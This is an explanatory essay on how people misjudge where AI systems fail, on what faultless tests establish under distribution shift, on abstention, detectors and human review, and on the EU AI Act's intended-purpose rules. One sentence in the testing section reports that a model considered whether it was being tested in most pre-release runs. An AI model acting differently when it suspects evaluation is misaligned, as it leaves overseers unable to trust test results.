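Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues tested this on 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. They released the results in 2023, and *Organization Science* published them in March 2026. The researchers randomly assigned each consultant to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

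Some of the consultants had to invent a product and plan how to sell it. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2 per cent more subtasks, worked about 25 per cent faster and produced work that graders rated about 32 per cent higher. The less skilled half gained more.

The others had to advise a company on its brands, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews. GPT-4 handled the figures correctly but missed a clue in the interviews that changed the answer. Consultants without AI were right 84.5 per cent of the time, those with GPT-4 70.6 per cent, and those who had also received the introduction 60 per cent. *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026), from Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute, attributes the failures to over-reliance. The consultants could do the task, but they followed GPT-4's analysis to the wrong conclusion.

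The researchers designed the brand case to be too hard for GPT-4, so the fall in accuracy doesn't show how often consultants meet such cases. The gap between the two groups given GPT-4 might also be due to chance, since only about 125 people in each worked on this case. Still, there is no sign that the introduction helped. Advice on prompts can teach people to get more out of a tool without teaching them when not to use it.

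Both assignments resembled the consultants' ordinary work, and nothing about the brand case showed that it was the one to do without GPT-4. Someone who knew GPT-4's limits could have used it only for the product assignment, and so done better there without doing worse on the brand case.

### Inferring one ability from another

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people form beliefs about what a model can do. They begin with two imaginary models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. One can do nothing else, while the other can also do multivariable calculus but not the single-variable calculus that students learn before it.

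Users soon find that the first model can do only arithmetic, and use it only for that. When they see the second model solve a problem in multivariable calculus, they assume it can do all of mathematics. If they then ask it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, it gets a third of them wrong, while the first model gets none of its questions wrong. The second model is at least as good on every question, but it gets more wrong in use because people give it questions it can't answer.

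To find out how people generalise, Vafa and colleagues asked survey participants how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a certain question correctly. Participants then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimates. The survey produced 18,972 judgements across 79 kinds of task. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people kept their original estimates. When they changed them, the changes were regular enough for a small language model, BERT, to predict many of them from the text of the questions.

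People's inferences about what a model can do could go badly wrong. Llama-2, for example, correctly answered a question about Hume's theory of morality but couldn't say which of two scenarios was clearly immoral, stabbing someone or taking away a child's games as a punishment. People who saw the first answer became more confident that it could answer the second question.

Vafa and colleagues then used BERT's estimates in place of people to compare eight models. Their score, from 0 to 1, is higher when confidence is high in right answers and low in wrong ones. They give wrong answers more weight when mistakes are more serious, and they express that seriousness as how sure a user must be before relying on the model.

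| Model | Score if users need to be 50% sure | Score if users need to be 99% sure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 was the best of the eight when mistakes mattered little and the worst when they mattered a lot. The second column is weaker evidence than it looks. At 99 per cent, the score is close to people's average doubt about the questions a model gets wrong. They would have been a little over 60 per cent confident in both GPT-4 and Alpaca on those questions, and with only 500 sampled pairs the small difference may be chance. The score also adjusts for how many questions each model gets wrong, so making fewer mistakes does not raise GPT-4's score. The comparison suggests that people are no better at guessing where GPT-4 will fail than where a much weaker model will, but it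 does not show that they should choose Alpaca when mistakes would be serious.

### Judging a machine by what people find hard

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) suggest that people make such mistakes because they expect a machine to find hard whatever humans find hard. They gave 414 school mathematics problems to ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, and to people. ChatGPT got 82 per cent right and people got 67 per cent. How hard people found a problem did not predict whether ChatGPT would solve it, but participants who had to forecast ChatGPT's results assumed that it did. When the share of people who failed a problem rose by ten percentage points, forecasts fell by about three points for ChatGPT and about six and a half for another person.

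In another experiment, 117 participants each decided 60 times whether to give a problem to a person or to an AI, and learned each time whether their choice had succeeded. People solved 78 per cent of the easy problems and 23 per cent of the hard ones. The AI solved 66 per cent of both, so the best policy was to give people the easy problems and the AI the hard ones. About half the participants saw a named AI that typed out its answers, and 34 per cent of them ended up giving it every problem, compared with 15 per cent of those who saw a nameless "black box".

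Over-trusting the AI did limited damage here. On ten easy and ten hard problems, the best policy would produce 14.4 right answers on average, compared with 13.2 if the AI handled every problem and 10.1 if people did.

People can also give up on a machine too soon. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 parents and expectant parents real mistakes by a parenting-advice chatbot. The answers were equally useless, but some were further from anything a person would say, such as a reply about baby food to a question about car seats. Of those who saw the stranger mistakes, 39 per cent chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49 per cent of the rest. Yet most of the chatbot's answers overall were very useful. These parents inferred a general lack of ability from a mistake no human would make, much as Descartes had.

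All these models are now old, and the brand case may be easy for a current one. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI's abilities, cautions that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth", so a model's age doesn't by itself make a result wrong, and somebody has to run the test again. Newer models have moved the limits, but habits of judging minds by human standards probably change more slowly. The limits are also still uneven. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes that models have passed expert level on many well-specified tasks but that people keep measurable advantages, including reliability over long tasks and calibration (how well confidence matches accuracy).

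### What 3,000 faultless tests establish

An organisation can rely on tests instead of its users' impressions. Suppose a pharmacy chain wants a program to check prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations. It tests the program on 3,000 past prescriptions and finds no wrong results.

If the program's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in 3,000 independent tests is (1 − *p*)^3000, which equals 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.1 per cent. A program with a higher failure rate would pass all 3,000 tests less than one time in 20, so the pharmacies can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.1 per cent. A statistical shortcut called the rule of three puts this upper limit at about 3/*n* after *n* tests without a failure.

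The pharmacies then put 100,000 prescriptions a month through the program. Suppose that 2 per cent of these are unlike anything in the tests, perhaps because they are for children or include a new drug, and that the program gets half of them wrong. The overall failure rate can then be as high as

0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 50% = 0.098% + 1% ≈ 1.1%.

The program could produce up to 1,098 wrong results a month, although the tests suggested no more than 100. Unfamiliar prescriptions account for 1,000 of the 1,098. If the program failed on every unfamiliar prescription, its error rate could reach 2.1 per cent, which is also the maximum the shift bound allows.

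Ten times as many tests of the same kind would only lower the 1.1 per cent to 1.01. Testing a hundred children's prescriptions would be far more useful, because the program would get about half of them wrong, making the fault obvious.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. If the pharmacies had produced the 3,000 prescriptions by changing the names and doses on 30 originals, they might have little more evidence than 30 tests would give, and 30 tests without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of almost 10 per cent. Results are even less representative if a model can tell that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being tested in 96 per cent of runs in a pre-release test.

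The figure the pharmacies are least likely to know is the 2 per cent, the share of prescriptions of a kind missing from the test set. A pharmacist could estimate it by comparing a random sample of live prescriptions with the test set. If 10 out of 500 were of a new kind, the true share would probably be between 1 and 3.7 per cent. But she would count only the differences that seemed important to her, and might miss others that affect the AI's output. A radiologist comparing chest X-rays from two hospitals, for example, might well have ignored the metal token beside the patient.

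### Keeping unfamiliar cases away from the program

The simplest remedy is to restrict what the program may handle. The pharmacies could exclude prescriptions for children and for any drug missing from the tests. This would be their equivalent of an operational design domain, and ordinary software could enforce it, since the patient's age and the drug's name are on the prescription. If this removed 1,500 of the 2,000 unfamiliar prescriptions, the other 500 would still get through because nobody anticipated what makes them different. Staff can also undermine a restriction. A busy pharmacist who has come to like the program might enter a child's prescription without the age.

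Another remedy is for the program to pass uncertain cases to a person instead of answering. The engineer C. K. Chow worked out the best rule for this in 1970. The program should answer only if its chance of being wrong, multiplied by the cost of a mistake, is less than the cost of passing the case on. If a pharmacist's check costs £2 and a wrong result costs £1,000 on average, the program should answer only when its chance of error is below 0.2 per cent.

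Chow's rule works only if the program can estimate its own chance of error, and such estimates are least reliable on unfamiliar cases. Suppose a program tells apples from melons by weight alone. It calculates *s* = 6 × (weight in kilograms − 1) and reports 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)) as its confidence that the object is a melon. For a 1.5-kilogram melon, this gives a reasonable 95 per cent. But the program would also classify a five-kilogram dumbbell as a melon, with an estimated chance of error below one in ten billion, because the dumbbell is even heavier than the melon. Matthias Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that the confidence of many common neural networks likewise approaches 100 per cent as an input becomes more and more extreme.

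Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI argued in 2025 that the usual tests train language models to guess, because they give one mark for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right then earns a tenth of a mark on average, while admitting ignorance earns nothing. If tests deducted nine marks for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the average score only when the model was more than 90 per cent sure.

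Engineers can build a separate detector that measures how much an input resembles the training or test cases, instead of relying on the program's confidence. Suppose a detector flags 90 per cent of the unfamiliar prescriptions and, by mistake, 5 per cent of the familiar ones. Each month it sends a pharmacist 1,800 unfamiliar prescriptions and 4,900 familiar ones, so nearly three-quarters of the alarms are false. The program decides the prescriptions that are not flagged. The table assumes that the detector works equally well on the 500 unfamiliar prescriptions left by the restriction.

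| Arrangement | Prescriptions the program decides | Wrong results among them, at most | Failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No safeguard | 100,000 | 1,098 | 1.10% |
| Restriction only | 98,500 | 348 | 0.35% |
| Detector only | 93,300 | 193 | 0.21% |
| Restriction and detector | 93,150 | 118 | 0.13% |

Real detectors can fail in surprising ways. In 2018 Eric Nalisnick and colleagues at DeepMind trained networks on small photographs of animals and vehicles to estimate how probable a picture was. The networks assigned higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to photographs like those they had been trained on.

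Unfamiliar input is also an imperfect sign that a program will fail. A new printer may change the look of every prescription without affecting the program's answers. A program can also fail on familiar input. A detector that checked only the board would have found nothing unusual in the nearly solved puzzles that Bhatia's program failed on, because the program's training solutions had all passed through such boards. With a large language model, it is hard to say what counts as unfamiliar, since few people outside the company know what is in the training data and almost any long request is one nobody has written before.

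### Reviewers and monitoring

Abstention and detection both pass cases to a person, who may also miss the mistake. The Waymo assistant, for example, wrongly said that the school bus had no active signals. Dreyfuss and Raux cite a study in which radiologists who received high-quality AI predictions became no more accurate, because they gave the predictions the wrong weight.

A better AI can make people worse at checking its work. Before the consultants' experiment, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to assess job applications with an AI's help. Those with the better AI spent less time on the applications and judged them less accurately than those with a poorer one.

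Rare mistakes are also hard to notice, even for someone who is trying. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people searching cluttered pictures for a tool missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16 per cent when one in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did.

Checking prescriptions is different from searching pictures, but these rates illustrate what could happen. If a pharmacist reviewed all 100,000 results, about one in 90 would be wrong, and she might miss 30 per cent of the 1,098 mistakes, or about 330. If she reviewed only the 6,700 that the detector had flagged, more than one in eight would be wrong, and she might miss 16 per cent of those 905 mistakes, or about 145. With the 193 mistakes that the detector failed to flag, the total missed would be about 340, roughly the same as before, but she would have checked only about a fifteenth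 as many results. A deployer that promises human review of every result may therefore gain less from it than the promise suggests.

After release, the pharmacies could re-examine a random sample of prescriptions each month. At a failure rate of 1.1 per cent, a sample of 300 would include at least one wrong result about 96 per cent of the time. A fault that affects one prescription in 10,000 would take about 30,000 checks to find with similar certainty, and patients would be exposed to it in the meantime. The checkers must not see the program's answer first. Waiting for complaints is worse, because a patient who falls ill may never connect the illness with a missed warning.

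Monitoring also has to start again when the system changes, because an update can introduce new faults, as one did in how Waymo's cars handled school buses. A company that rents a language model over the internet may find that the developer has replaced the version the company tested.

### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

European law also ties safety to a stated range of use. The EU AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents determine that purpose. EU law on medical devices already worked this way.

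The intended purpose largely decides whether a system counts as high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses such as screening job applicants, marking examinations and deciding who gets public benefits. The provider of such a system must test it for its purpose, use data that suit the people and settings involved, and plan for reasonably foreseeable misuse. The provider must also design the system so that human overseers can stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it. The organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, must follow the instructions and monitor how the system works. If a deployer changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk, the deployer takes on the provider's duties.

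These high-risk duties do not apply yet because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has delayed them (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The duties for the uses in Annex III were due to apply from August 2026. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives the new date as 2 December 2027. For AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as lifts, the date has moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

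The approach suits a program like IDx-DR, whose purpose is narrow enough to test. It fits general-purpose models badly because "helping with whatever the user asks" does not define a set of cases to test. A provider can say that its chatbot is not for medical or legal decisions, but people will still ask it about their headaches and their leases. The duty to plan for foreseeable misuse does not solve this, since it covers only systems that are already high-risk, usually because of their intended purpose. Someone who asks about his own headache does not count as a deployer, because the Act excludes personal use. The high-risk rules may therefore not require anyone to find out how well the chatbot answers questions about headaches.

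The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Developers must document their models, and developers of the most powerful ones must also assess and reduce large-scale risks. These duties depend on a model's general capabilities and the computing power used to train it. They are sensible for a product without a fixed purpose, but they don't establish that the model is reliable for any particular job. Companies that build on the model must establish that. For example, a firm that uses such a model to build a tool for screening job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system. It will have to show that the tool works, relying only on the documentation that the model's developer gives it.

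### When a deployer can ignore the difference

If a deployer can reliably check every answer, and each answer is worth the effort of checking, the deployer doesn't need to know whether the system has a general ability or only appears to. A formal proof meets this condition, and so does a suggested password for a file, which the deployer can check by trying it.

Without such a check, the deployer can still ignore the difference if the cases the system handles match those it was tested on, and something other than the system's own judgement keeps other cases out. Swedish breast screening comes close to meeting this condition, because the clinics know whom they have invited and which scanner they use. A new scanner or an updated model calls for new tests, because the match may no longer hold. The condition also fails if somebody profits from the system's mistakes. Once forgers learn which prescriptions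 the pharmacies' program gets wrong, they will send more of them, just as players exploited KataGo's mistakes by building rings.

A deployer that can't establish any of this may still be able to tolerate the worst case. Suppose a company sorts its customers' emails with a program that has the same test record as the pharmacies' program, and again 2 per cent of live messages are unfamiliar. The program saves a minute per message, and each message sent to the wrong department wastes ten. Even if the program fails on every unfamiliar message, the average loss is at most 0.021 × 10 = 0.21 minutes per message, so the company still saves time, however the program works internally. For the pharmacies, the same worst case means about 2,100 wrong results a month, any of which might leave a patient taking two drugs that are deadly together.
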